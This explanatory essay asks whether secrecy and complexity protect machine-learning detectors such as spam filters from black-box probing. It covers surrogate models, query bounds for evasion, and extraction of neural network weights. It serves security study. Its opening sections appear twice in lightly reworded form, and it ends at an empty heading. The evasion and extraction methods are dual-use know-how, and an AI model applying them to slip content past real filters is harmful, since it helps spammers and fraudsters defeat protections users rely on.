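# Whether secrecy and complexity protect detection classifiers from reverse engineering and black-box probing

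## What secrecy and complexity are supposed to do for a detector

A detector is a classifier that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless. Mail providers use detectors to catch spam and phishing, antivirus companies use them to catch malware, and banks use them to catch fraud. Most modern detectors are built with machine learning. The owner collects examples of both kinds and trains a model to separate them. Unlike most other classifiers, a detector gets some of its inputs from people who want its verdict to be wrong. Spammers earn nothing from a message that lands in the junk folder, so they have reason to study the filter and write messages that get past it.

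Owners of detectors often try to protect them through secrecy (withholding the model, its features, its training data or its scores) or complexity (adding features, layers, component models or nonlinearity). They hope that studying the detector will then take outsiders too much effort. Spam filters were among the first test cases. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to papers from 2004 and 2005, which showed that a few careful changes to a spam message's content could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable.

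### A spam filter and its parts

Suppose a mail provider filters incoming messages using measured properties of each one, called features, such as how often the word "free" occurs, how many links there are, or how old the sender's domain is. Spambase, a public dataset that researchers often use, describes each of 4,600 emails by 57 such numbers. The filter treats two emails with the same feature values identically, however different they look to a reader.

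The simplest design is a linear filter, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the email if the sum exceeds a threshold. Treating each feature as a dimension makes every email a point in space, and the decision boundary is the surface between the points that the filter flags and the points that it passes. This boundary is flat for a linear filter, but it can bend and fold for a neural network or an ensemble (several component models that vote).

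Someone with white-box access knows the model's structure and weights. A spammer usually has only black-box access. They can open an account with the provider, send a message to it and see which folder the message lands in. Each such test is a query, and choosing queries to learn about the filter is called probing. The spammer gets back only a hard label, inbox or junk, without a score. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) point out in *'Security Theater'* that these probes travel through the same channel as everyone else's mail, so the provider cannot simply close that channel.

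The spammer can also build a surrogate model by collecting their own spam and legitimate mail, labeling it with the filter's answers where they can get them, and training a second filter to imitate the first. They can inspect the surrogate and query it without limit. A message crafted to pass the surrogate is said to transfer if it also passes the real filter.

Most real attackers know something about a detector, but not everything. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the detector's training data, feature set, learning algorithm and learned parameters, and an attacker may know any combination of these. They are sceptical of attacks that claim to need no knowledge. Someone attacking a spam filter knows its purpose, and therefore roughly what mail the provider trained it on. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes could affect the verdict. In their malware example, inserting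 code that never executes will not change the verdict of a detector that watches programs as they run, so an attacker who tries this learns nothing useful from the answers. Keeping the kind of features secret can therefore waste an attacker's effort, but the owner of a "black box" detector can hide less than the term implies.

### Passing one message, passing many, copying the filter

An attacker may want to get only one message past the detector, such as a forged invoice sent to one company's accounts department. They need to find just one version that the detector passes and that is close enough to the original to still work as a forgery. They can do this without knowing where the rest of the detector's decision boundary lies.

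A spam campaign must get thousands of messages past the filter, and they have to differ from one another. Otherwise the provider can blacklist the first one a user reports and everything that resembles it. Getting so many different messages through takes more knowledge of the filter, or more ways past it, than getting one through.

Copying the whole model, which researchers call model extraction, is a different task. A competitor might do it to get the product without paying for the data, or an attacker might do it to learn which features matter most. A faithful copy has to match the original across the whole range of inputs, including those no spammer would write.

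These goals take very different amounts of effort to achieve, and they are easy to confuse. Showing that a filter is hard to copy does little to show that it is hard to get an invoice past it.

### The case for protection

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue for transparency overall in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but they grant that the idea that concealment helps is "in a technical sense correct". If the owner builds the best system they can and also declines to explain it, attackers may have to work out how it functions before they can look for weaknesses.

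Secrecy is supposed to keep attackers from learning which features a detector uses. A spammer who does not know that the filter weighs the age of the sender's domain may spend weeks rewording messages to no effect. Detectors also have a reason for secrecy that locks and ciphers lack, because a feature is useful only while it correlates with spam. Once spammers know that the filter counts a certain word, they stop using that word. Hall and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. They know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful merely because its owner describes it. They still see important benefits in disclosure, because an analyst who cannot see what a system optimises will misunderstand it.

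Complexity adds a second obstacle. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe a family of defences that aim to make a model hard to reverse engineer with a limited number of probes. Designers either choose features that are hard to mimic or spread the weight over many features. Suppose a message exceeds a linear spam filter's threshold by 4 points. If one word contributes 5 points, the spammer only has to delete that word. If twenty words contribute a quarter of a point each, the spammer has to delete sixteen of them, which may remove much of the advertisement.

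That second kind of protection does not depend on ignorance, since a spammer who knows every weight still has to remove sixteen words. An irregular boundary helps by being hard to map. With 57 features, 58 numbers (the weights and the threshold) fully describe a flat boundary. An irregular one may have no short description, and what a spammer learns at one point on it may not hold at a nearby point. "Complexity" covers both effects, but only the difficulty of mapping the boundary is relevant to the argument about secrecy.

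Finally, a spammer who queries the filter has to open accounts, send messages and wait. A provider that notices a new account receiving a long series of odd, slightly different messages can close it. Sethi and colleagues' experiments accordingly give the attacker a fixed number of probes that can be made without detection. On this view, the owner only needs to make studying the filter cost more than the spam will earn, or more than moving to another provider.

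### The reply

A spammer can use a substitute for the provider's model, as long as messages that pass the substitute usually pass the real filter too. The substitute runs on the spammer's own computer, where the spammer can query it freely without being observed. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the common explanation for why this works, which is that different models often share a large part of their errors, so an input that the substitute misclassifies is likely to be misclassified by the original too (how likely depends partly on the complexity of the models).

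Sethi and colleagues conclude in *'Security Theater'* that an attacker only has to learn a detector well enough to evade it. Their simulated attacker had 1,000 probes and saw only whether each one was accepted or rejected. It probed around the decision boundary, trained a linear surrogate on the results and used the surrogate to screen 2,000 attack samples. Against linear detectors on ten datasets, an average of 91.2 per cent of the samples passed. On one dataset, Qsar, 99 per cent passed even though the surrogate classified only 42 per cent of the original data correctly, worse than random guessing.

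I would not lean on the Qsar figure.

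## What secrecy and complexity are supposed to do for a detector

A detector is a classifier that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless. Mail providers use detectors against spam and phishing, antivirus companies against malware, and banks against fraud. Owners build most modern detectors by collecting examples of both kinds and training a machine learning model to separate them. Unlike most other classifiers, detectors receive some of their inputs from people who want the classification to be wrong. Spammers earn nothing from messages that land in the junk folder, so they have a reason to study the filter and write messages that get past it.

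Owners of detectors often try to protect them with secrecy (withholding the model, its features, its training data or its scores) or complexity (adding features, layers, component models or nonlinearity). They hope this will make the detector too much work for outsiders to study. Spam filters were among the first test cases. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, traces the field to papers from 2004 and 2005, which showed that a few careful changes to a spam message could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable.

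### A spam filter and its parts

A mail provider's filter classifies each incoming message by its measured properties, called features, such as how often the word "free" occurs, how many links there are, or how old the sender's domain is. Spambase, a public research dataset, describes each of 4,600 emails by 57 numbers. If two emails have the same numbers, the filter treats them identically, however different they look to a reader.

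The simplest design is a linear filter, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the email if the sum exceeds a threshold. If each feature is treated as a dimension, every email is a point, and the decision boundary is the surface between the points that the filter flags and those it passes. This boundary is flat for a linear filter, but it can bend and fold for a neural network or an ensemble (several component models that vote).

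Someone with white-box access knows the model's structure and weights. A spammer usually has only black-box access. They can query the filter by opening an account with the provider, sending that account a message and checking which folder it lands in. Each query returns a hard label, inbox or junk, with no score. Choosing queries to learn about the filter is called probing. *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) points out that such probes travel through the same channel as everyone else's input, so the provider cannot simply close it.

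The spammer can also build a surrogate model. They collect spam and legitimate mail of their own, label it with the filter's answers where they can get them, and train a second filter to imitate the first. They can inspect the surrogate and query it without limit. A message crafted to pass the surrogate is said to transfer if it also passes the real filter.

Most real attackers know something about the detector but not everything. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the detector's training data, feature set, learning algorithm and learned parameters, any combination of which an attacker may know. They are sceptical of claims that an attack needs no knowledge at all. Someone attacking a spam filter knows what it is for, and so knows roughly what kind of mail the provider trained it on. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes could affect the result. In their malware example,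 the detector watches programs as they run, so inserting code that never executes does not change its output, and an attacker who tries this learns nothing useful. Keeping the type of features secret can therefore waste an attacker's effort, but the owner of a "black box" detector cannot keep everything about it secret.

### Passing one message, passing many, copying the filter

An attacker who wants to get a single message through, such as a forged invoice to one company's accounts department, needs only one version that the detector passes and that is close enough to the original to still work as a forgery. They don't need to know where the rest of the detector's decision boundary lies.

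A spam campaign needs to get thousands of messages past the filter, and they have to differ from one another. Otherwise the provider can blacklist the first one a user reports, along with everything that resembles it. Getting that many different messages through takes more knowledge of the filter, or more ways past it, than getting a single message through.

Someone might instead try to copy the whole model, which researchers call model extraction. A competitor might want the product without paying for the data, or an attacker might want to know which features matter most. A faithful copy has to match the original across the whole range of inputs, including those no spammer would write.

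These goals take very different amounts of effort to achieve, and they are easy to confuse. Proof that a filter is hard to copy is poor evidence that it is hard to get an invoice past it.

### The case for protection

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) calls the idea that concealment helps "in a technical sense correct", though it argues for transparency on the whole. If the owner builds the best system they can and also declines to explain it, attackers may have to work out how it functions before they can look for weaknesses.

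Keeping a detector's features secret can waste an attacker's effort. A spammer who does not know that the filter weighs the age of the sender's domain may spend weeks rewording messages to no effect. Detectors also have a reason for secrecy that locks and ciphers lack, because a feature is useful only while it correlates with spam. Once spammers know that the filter counts a certain word, they stop using it. Hall and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. They know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful merely because its owner describes it. They still see important benefits in disclosure, because an analyst who cannot see what a system optimises will understand it only in part.

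Complexity adds another obstacle. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe a family of defences that aim to make a model hard to reverse engineer with a limited number of probes. Designers either choose features that are hard to mimic or spread the weight over many features. If a message exceeds a linear spam filter's threshold by 4 points and one word contributes 5, the spammer only has to delete that word. If twenty words contribute a quarter of a point each, the spammer has to remove sixteen of them, which may leave little of the advertisement.

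Spreading the weight across many words protects the filter even against a spammer who knows every weight, because they still have to remove sixteen words. An irregular boundary protects the filter by being hard to map. With 57 features, 58 numbers (the weights and the threshold) fully describe a flat boundary, but an irregular one may have no short description, and what a spammer learns at one point may not hold nearby. People call both effects "complexity", but only the second depends on the attacker not knowing the boundary.

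Finally, querying the filter takes time and effort, since the spammer has to open accounts, send messages and wait. A provider can close a new account if it notices the account receiving a long series of odd, slightly different messages. The attacker in *'Security Theater'* therefore has a fixed number of probes to make before anyone notices. On this view, the owner only needs studying the filter to cost more than the spam will earn, or more than moving on to another provider.

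### The reply

A spammer can test messages on an inexact substitute for the provider's model, as long as messages that pass the substitute usually pass the real filter too. The substitute runs on the spammer's own computer, where extra queries are free and nobody is watching. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the common explanation for why this works, which is that different models often share a large part of their errors. An input that fools the substitute is therefore likely to fool the original, though how likely depends partly on the models' complexity.

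Sethi and colleagues conclude that an attacker only has to learn a detector well enough to evade it. They gave a simulated attacker 1,000 probes and showed it only whether the detector accepted or rejected each one. The attacker probed around the decision boundary, trained a linear surrogate on the answers and used the surrogate to screen 2,000 attack samples. Against linear detectors on ten datasets, an average of 91.2 per cent of the samples passed. On one dataset, Qsar, the surrogate classified only 42 per cent of the original data correctly, worse than a coin toss, but 99 per cent of the attack samples still passed.

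The Qsar figure deserves little weight. In a companion attack that used no surrogate and made random changes to samples the detector already accepted, 99 per cent of the exploratory probes on Qsar passed too. Almost anything near legitimate data got through, so even a useless surrogate would have looked good. On Spambase, the surrogate was right 59 per cent of the time and 71 per cent of the samples passed, with a spread of 20 points either way. The samples were lists of feature values, and the experiment did not turn them back into emails to check whether they would still work as spam. The attacker also knew the number, range and type of the features in advance, which is what a secretive owner would most want to hide. The experiment is decent evidence that hiding the model type and the training data adds little once the attacker knows the features, but it did not test hiding the features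 themselves.

Complexity did not consistently protect detectors in the same experiments. On Spambase, a single decision tree let through 11 per cent of the samples screened with a surrogate model, while a random forest, an ensemble of fifty such trees, let through 98 per cent.

Another objection to secrecy is that owners who trust it have less reason to look for weaknesses. If rewording one sentence can defeat a spam filter, the filter has that weakness even before a spammer finds it. Secrecy delays the discovery, but it also keeps away outside researchers who might have reported the problem. Hall and colleagues accept obscurity as one measure among many but object to it as the main protection, because it gives owners a false sense of security.

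### Four ways of withholding information

Biggio and Roli separate security by design, where the designer assumes an attacker who knows everything, from security by obscurity, where the designer hides information from an attacker who has to probe. They give four examples of security by obscurity:

- Vary the collection of training data, by gathering it at different times and places. A spammer who assembles similar mail is then less sure that it resembles the provider's.
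- Use classifiers that are hard to reverse engineer, such as ensembles.
- Deny access to the classifier or to its training data. A mail provider can do this only in part, because every account holder can see which folder a message went to.
- Randomise the output, so that the attacker gets imperfect feedback.

Randomising a classifier's output makes it less accurate. Sethi and colleagues, in their paper on dynamic defence, mention an example in which the classifier gives its correct prediction with a probability of only 0.8. A spam filter built that way would misclassify one message in five, including legitimate mail. The noise may also fail to hide the filter's true answer. If the filter draws new noise each time, a spammer who sends the same message five times and takes the majority verdict recovers that answer about 94 per cent of the time.

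Biggio and Roli call it an open issue whether, and how far, randomisation makes it harder to learn a proper surrogate model. They add that hiding information may not help at all. Their example is gradient masking, which hides the direction in which changing an input would most affect the model's output. Attackers get around it by working out that direction on a surrogate. Even ensembles can worsen security if the designer combines the component models badly.

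### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers had a version of this argument as early as 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. In modern terms, *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should consider everything else public knowledge. Claude Shannon's shorter version was "the enemy knows the system". Neither version requires designers to publish the system, but they must plan as though it were already public.

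The reason is that a key is easier to replace than a cipher. An army that loses a key can pick another the same day, but if its safety depended on keeping the cipher's design secret and the design leaks, it has to invent a new cipher and distribute it to everyone. Petitcolas concludes more generally that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

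A spam filter has no obvious key. Its learned weights resemble one in that they are a string of numbers the provider can replace by retraining, but a good key is arbitrary, whereas the weights depend on the mail. A filter retrained on similar mail with the same features will probably end up with a similar boundary, so much of what a spammer learned about the old filter still holds. Every verdict also reveals a little about where the boundary lies. Hall and colleagues note that ordinary security usually has a clear line between a system's design and the private data inside it, and that machine learning blurs this line because the training data shape how the system behaves.

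Researchers have nevertheless applied the principle to machine learning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that anyone proposing a defence should generally assume the attacker knows everything about how it works, though it allows that keeping a limited amount of information secret can be acceptable. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) went further in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* and gave a classifier a secret key.

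### How to compare the evidence

Studies of these questions report different quantities, and a detector can do well on one and badly on another.

The most common measure of an attack's difficulty is the number of queries it needs. This should count only queries to the real detector, since the attacker can query a surrogate freely. The count means little unless we also know what the detector returns, because a score reveals far more than a hard label. Money and time matter separately from the query count, since a thousand queries might take minutes through a programming interface but weeks through a set of mail accounts that the provider keeps closing.

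Agreement is the share of inputs on which a surrogate and the detector give the same verdict. A poor surrogate can still have high agreement. If a filter flags one message in a hundred, a surrogate that passes everything agrees with it 99 per cent of the time but is useless to a spammer. Agreement also differs from accuracy. In *'Security Theater'*, the linear Spambase detector classified 91 per cent of emails correctly and its surrogate 59 per cent. If both figures refer to the same emails, agreement could be anywhere from 50 to 68 per cent.

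The evasion rate is the share of the attacker's inputs that the detector fails to flag. Evasion rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies checked that the altered inputs were still harmful and both started with inputs that the detector would have flagged unaltered.

The last measure is how long the attacker's knowledge stays valid. In 2005 spammers began to put their text into attached images, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with text recognition, and spammers then added noise to the images. Each trick worked only for a time, and a secret that lasts a week is very useful to a provider that changes its filter every week. Sethi and colleagues track two delays: how long an attacker takes to evade the detector, and how long the defender then takes to notice and retrain. They argue that complex and restrictive models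 can lengthen both. An attacker who has learned to satisfy such a model sends messages that closely resemble legitimate mail, so the defender has trouble spotting them and separating them out for retraining.

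## How many queries evasion needs in theory

The number of queries is the only one of these measures that theorists can bound without building a detector. They pick a family of detectors, such as all linear filters, and work out how many queries an attacker needs to get past any member of it. The most important question is how fast that number grows with the number of features. If it grows polynomially, for instance as the square of the number of features, extra features only slow the attacker down, but if it grows exponentially, doubling with every few features, an attacker who relies on queries alone would need too many to evade a detector with several hundred features.

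### The cheapest change that passes

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) sets out the problem in the form that later work uses. The attacker has one message that the filter flags, one that it passes, and an ideal message, the spam they would most like to send. A cost function measures how far any other message falls short of the ideal. In the simplest version, the cost is the number of words the spammer adds or removes. In a weighted version, losing the product's name counts for more than losing an adjective.

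The attacker wants the lowest-cost message that the filter passes. Without a cost function the problem would be trivial, because the attacker already has a legitimate message that passes. Lowd and Meek call a family of detectors learnable if some algorithm finds this lowest-cost message for every detector in the family, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the detector. If the lowest-cost message is too hard to find, they accept one whose cost is within a fixed factor of the minimum.

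The researchers assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of feature values. They call this an idealisation, and it matters a good deal when someone applies the results to a real filter.

### Linear filters

Suppose each feature can take any numerical value. The attacker starts from the flagged message and changes its features one at a time to match the passed message. When the verdict flips, the feature they just changed must have a non-zero weight. Finding that feature takes at most one query per feature. The attacker then adjusts the message until it only just passes, and measures how much each other feature must change to flip the verdict. A feature that needs half as large a change as another has twice its weight.

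Once the attacker knows the approximate weights, the lowest-cost evasion is easy to find. When the boundary is flat, changing several features is never better than changing only the one that lowers the score most per unit of cost. Suppose a spam email scores 4 points over the threshold, and each unit of cost lowers the score by 2 points on one feature or 1 point on another. The spammer should change only the first feature, at a cost of 2 units. Lowd and Meek prove that this procedure gets as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes with polynomially many queries.

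Many spam filters only record whether a word is present. The attacker can change such a yes/no (Boolean) feature only once, so they have to combine changes, which makes the problem harder. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination is the subset-sum problem (finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total). No known method solves it quickly in every case. Lowd and Meek prove that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, like subset-sum.

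The attacker doesn't need to know this. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts with a legitimate message and lists every way it differs from the ideal spam. It undoes each difference it can without the filter flagging the message. It then looks for pairs of differences that it can replace with a single other change. When neither step works any more, the message has at most twice as many changes from the ideal spam as the minimum needed to pass the filter, provided that every change is equally undesirable to the attacker.

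They tested an optimised version on two linear filters that they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 Boolean features. The simulated attacker could change only words from a list, except when searching for a first word that flipped the verdict. Against a naive Bayes filter, an attacker with a list of 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000 queries and had to change 23 words. An attacker with 1,000 random words from the filter's features needed only 23,000 queries, because there were fewer words to search, but had to change 31 words. Not knowing most of the features therefore meant changing about eight more words. The medians leave out failed runs, though, and in 16.3 per cent of runs against naive Bayes the attacker never found a first word that flipped the verdict. The worst run took about 6.5 million queries.

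The distribution of weights also affected how hard a filter was to evade. The second filter, a maximum entropy model, had more large weights than naive Bayes. The dictionary attacker evaded it with a median of 10 changed words and 119,000 queries, both less than half of what naive Bayes required. This supports designers who spread weight over many features, although both filters were linear and the attacker never changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words.

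### Convex regions

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the analysis to detectors for which either the flagged inputs or the passed inputs form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear filters are a special case, because both sides of a flat boundary are convex. The inside of a sphere is also convex, so the analysis covers some intrusion detectors that draw a sphere around normal traffic and flag everything outside it.

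Suppose the flagged region is convex and the attacker's cost is the sum of the changes to each feature, weighted if some changes cost more than others. The attacker picks a cost, say 32 units, and changes a single feature as far as that cost allows, first upwards and then downwards, before trying the next feature. For 57 features, this takes at most 114 queries. If the detector flags all 114 inputs, it must also flag every other input that costs 32 units or less, because those inputs lie between the 114 and a convex region contains everything between its points. Evasion therefore costs more than 32 units. If one of the 114 inputs passes, evasion costs 32 units or less. The attacker can then drop every direction already flagged at 32, since the detector will flag those directions at all lower costs too.

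### A worked count

The attacker repeats this test at different costs until they find the minimum. Suppose they know that the cheapest passing change in one direction costs between 1 and 1,024 units. It is better to halve this interval on a logarithmic scale than in the ordinary way. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power 10, the first query tests a cost of 2 to the power 5, or 32. If the detector flags that input, the next query tests about 181, and if not, about 5.7. Ordinary halving would start at about 512 and could take 14 queries to get within 10 per cent, because a minimum near 1 has to be located to within a tenth of a unit.

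Each query halves the range of possible exponents, which starts out 10 wide. After six queries it is 10/64 wide, and the upper and lower limits differ by 11.4 per cent. After seven it is 10/128 wide and they differ by 5.6 per cent. Seven queries are therefore enough for 10 per cent accuracy. In general, if the upper limit is *G* times the lower one and the attacker wants to be within a factor of 1 + ε, the number of steps is

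*L* = log₂( log₂ *G* / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up.

If the range were much wider, with the cost anywhere between 1 and about a million, the search would take only eight queries instead of seven.

The number of directions matters far more. With *D* features there are 2*D* directions, and the search takes at most 2*D* × *L* queries:

| Features | Directions | Most queries the search needs (*L* = 7) | Fewest any method can guarantee |
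|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 114 | 798 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 | 1,000 |
| 23,000 | 46,000 | 322,000 | 23,000 |

The last column comes from Nelson and colleagues' proof that, against the worst detector in the family, no method can succeed with fewer queries than there are features. They also describe a variant whose query count grows with the square root of *L* instead of *L* itself. With 57 features and seven steps, the variant's bound is 805 queries, slightly above the original method's 798. At eight steps, which 5 per cent accuracy would require here, the variant's bound is lower (806 queries against 912).

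If the passed region is convex, as with the sphere around normal traffic, the single-feature test no longer works, because the passing input that needs the least change may combine changes to several features. Nelson and colleagues instead use a randomised search, whose query count grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. This growth is polynomial, but with 57 features the fifth power is about 600 million.

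### Evading without copying

The attacker in the worked example ends up with one passing input close to the original attack and a proof that no passing input is much closer, but learns little else about the detector. For general convex regions, finding out how the detector treats inputs elsewhere would take exponentially many queries. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2009 proof of this by Rademacher and Goyal. So some detectors are infeasible to copy but fairly easy to evade with almost the smallest possible change to the attack.

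Copying a detector, known as model extraction, is closely related to active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled because labels are expensive. In model extraction, the detector provides the labels. Both the active learner and the attacker start with all the models that could be correct and use each answer to rule some out. Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to copy the detector has to continue until the remaining candidates rarely disagree about any input, while one who only wants to evade it can stop after finding a single input that is a near-optimal evasion for every remaining candidate, even if the candidates disagree about almost everything else.

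Efficient copying still implies efficient evasion in many cases. Lowd and Meek note that if an attacker can learn a rule over yes/no features with polynomially many queries, they can search their own copy for the optimal evasion without any further queries. However, being able to evade a rule efficiently does not imply being able to copy it efficiently.

### Where the number of queries explodes

Lowd and Meek give an example of a detector that no query strategy can evade efficiently. It has only yes/no features and passes exactly two combinations of them. The attacker already has one and would prefer the other, but can't use the flagged inputs to work out where it is and has to guess. With 57 features there are about 144 quadrillion combinations. Such a detector would be useless as a mail filter, but it shows that no efficient method works for all detectors.

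Nelson and colleagues found exponential growth in a less contrived setting, which depends on how the attacker measures cost. Suppose the flagged region is convex and the cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal message, instead of the sum of the changes. The inputs within a given cost now form a ball, whereas before they formed a diamond with 2*D* corners. The attacker could check the whole diamond by checking its corners, but a ball has none. Enclosing it takes a number of points that grows exponentially with the number of features. To get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, any method needs at least

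( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((*D* − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For other measures that penalise large changes to a single feature more than proportionally, they prove exponential growth only when the attacker wants to get sufficiently close to the minimum.

This protection depends heavily on how close to the minimum the attacker needs to get. With 57 features, the formula gives about 8 × 10²⁰ queries for an attacker who wants to be within 10 per cent of the minimum, but only about 2,700 for one who will accept twice the minimum. An attacker who will accept eight times the minimum can use the 798-query single-feature search from the worked example. An owner could rely on the exponential bound only if settling for a few times the minimum would ruin the attack.

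An irregular boundary breaks the guarantee for a different reason. Suppose the detector flags a message if the spammer changes feature A by 10 units, or feature B by 10 units, but passes it if they change both by 5. This can't happen when the flagged region is convex, because the mixed change lies halfway between the other two, but it can if the region has holes. The single-feature search would then miss the mixed change and wrongly indicate that evasion takes more than 10 units of total change. Checking every mixture would again make the number of queries grow exponentially. The search along a single direction can also fail. If changes between 3 and 4 units pass, those between 4 and 100 do not, and those above 100 do, then a search that starts at 32 will converge on 100 and miss the smaller changes that pass.

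In both cases the attacker can no longer be sure that the result is close to the smallest change that evades detection, but they still have a message that passes, because the search only replaces a passing message with one that needs less change. Irregularity can even help the attacker. The hole at 5 and 5 allows an evasion with little change, which a detector with a convex flagged region would not have offered, and an attacker might find it by luck or with a surrogate model. Adding complexity therefore takes a detector outside the family for which evasion is provably easy, but this doesn't prove that evading it is hard.

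### Recovering a neural network exactly

Neural networks have irregular boundaries of this kind, but researchers have shown that, under certain conditions, an attacker can recover a network's weights from queries, which turns black-box access into white-box access.

The attacks exploit a common building block called the ReLU. A neuron with a ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, 3 × max(0, *x* − 2) is zero until *x* reaches 2 and then rises by 3 for each unit of *x*. Anyone who can see the output can find the kink at 2 and the slope of 3 after it. The output of a whole network consists of flat pieces that meet at such kinks, where one neuron switches on or off. If the slope at a kink changes twice as much in one input direction as in another, the neuron gives the first input twice the weight of the second.

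Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this to recover networks one layer at a time. Once they know the first layer, they can account for its effect and recover the second in the same way. They needed some 3 million queries and less than an hour to recover a network of about 100,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. The copy's output differed from the original's by less than one ten-millionth on any input. They compare the problem to recovering a cipher's key by choosing the messages it encrypts, and remark that cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand this, while designers of neural networks do not try to prevent it.

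Their attack relied on strong assumptions. The attacker knew the network's architecture, could submit any input, and saw the raw numerical output to 64-bit precision. For many neurons, the method also couldn't determine on which side of its kink the neuron is active, so they tried every combination within a layer. This is feasible for a few tens of neurons, but a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so at that point width looked like a real barrier.

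That obstacle lasted until 2023, when *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues) showed how to determine each neuron's active side separately. The method nudges the input in a direction that strongly affects the chosen neuron and barely affects the others. A nudge towards the active side changes the output, while the ReLU blocks a nudge the other way. On an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, the method determined all 2,048 sides in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The demonstration covered only this step, and the rest of the extraction relies on the 2020 method, which also needs polynomially many queries.

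### Hard labels and depth

A spammer who sees only which folder a message lands in cannot measure slopes. The raw output shows every kink along a path, but a hard label changes only where the path crosses the decision boundary. Before 2024, this looked like a strong reason to withhold scores. The first attack of this kind on hard labels, by Chen and colleagues, needed exponential time, and they demonstrated it on networks with at most four neurons.

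Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, solved the problem by following the decision boundary, which is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds a point on the boundary, moves along it until it bends, and measures its direction on both sides. With enough bends from the same neuron, the attacker can work out that neuron's weights. Using only labels, they recovered all 935,370 parameters of an image classifier with four hidden layers, so withholding scores does not, in principle, keep a network's weights secret.

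Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov mention a proof that, for a learner who sees only statistics about the examples, networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper. This gave a theoretical reason to expect depth to protect classifiers, but the proof does not cover attackers who choose individual queries, because they are not limited to such statistics.

The best evidence that depth is an obstacle is Ito, Miura and Todo's 2025 paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The 2024 attack can recover a neuron only if some of the attacker's inputs switch it on and others switch it off. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on two small image datasets and measured how often each neuron switched. For the neurons in each layer that were closest to being always on or always off, the chance of seeing the rarer state fell exponentially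 with depth. When they ran the boundary search, it found a neuron's bends in proportion to how often the neuron switched. Finding the neurons that switch least would therefore take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth.

An attacker can ignore neurons that are always off, since they contribute nothing, but a neuron that is always on affects every later layer. Ito and colleagues show that missing even one introduces errors that can stop the attack. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had earlier found no such neurons in their trained eight-layer networks, and expected the next layer's weights to absorb the effect of any that did occur. The two findings are compatible because the earlier attack used numerical outputs and targeted networks less than half as deep.

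Ito and colleagues also propose getting round the obstacle by inferring the missing neuron from its influence on the next layer, where bends are easier to find. The resulting copy may have different weights from the original, but it should give the same outputs as long as the neurons that rarely switch stay in their usual state. An attacker who wants to predict the detector's verdicts loses almost nothing, since a neuron that never switches in a trillion inputs is unlikely to switch on the next email. Depth therefore makes it hard to recover every weight from labels alone, but does much less to stop an attacker from copying what the network does.

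Work in 2026 made these attacks faster and tried to remove some of their remaining assumptions. The 2024 attack spends much of its time working out which bends belong to the same neuron. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes a shortcut that speeds up extraction by several orders of magnitude, with tests on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) consider attackers who do not know the architecture. Kurian and Aysu presented what they called the first defence against this type of extraction, which changes how the owner trains the network. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes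 an attack on that defence.

### What these bounds say about a real detector

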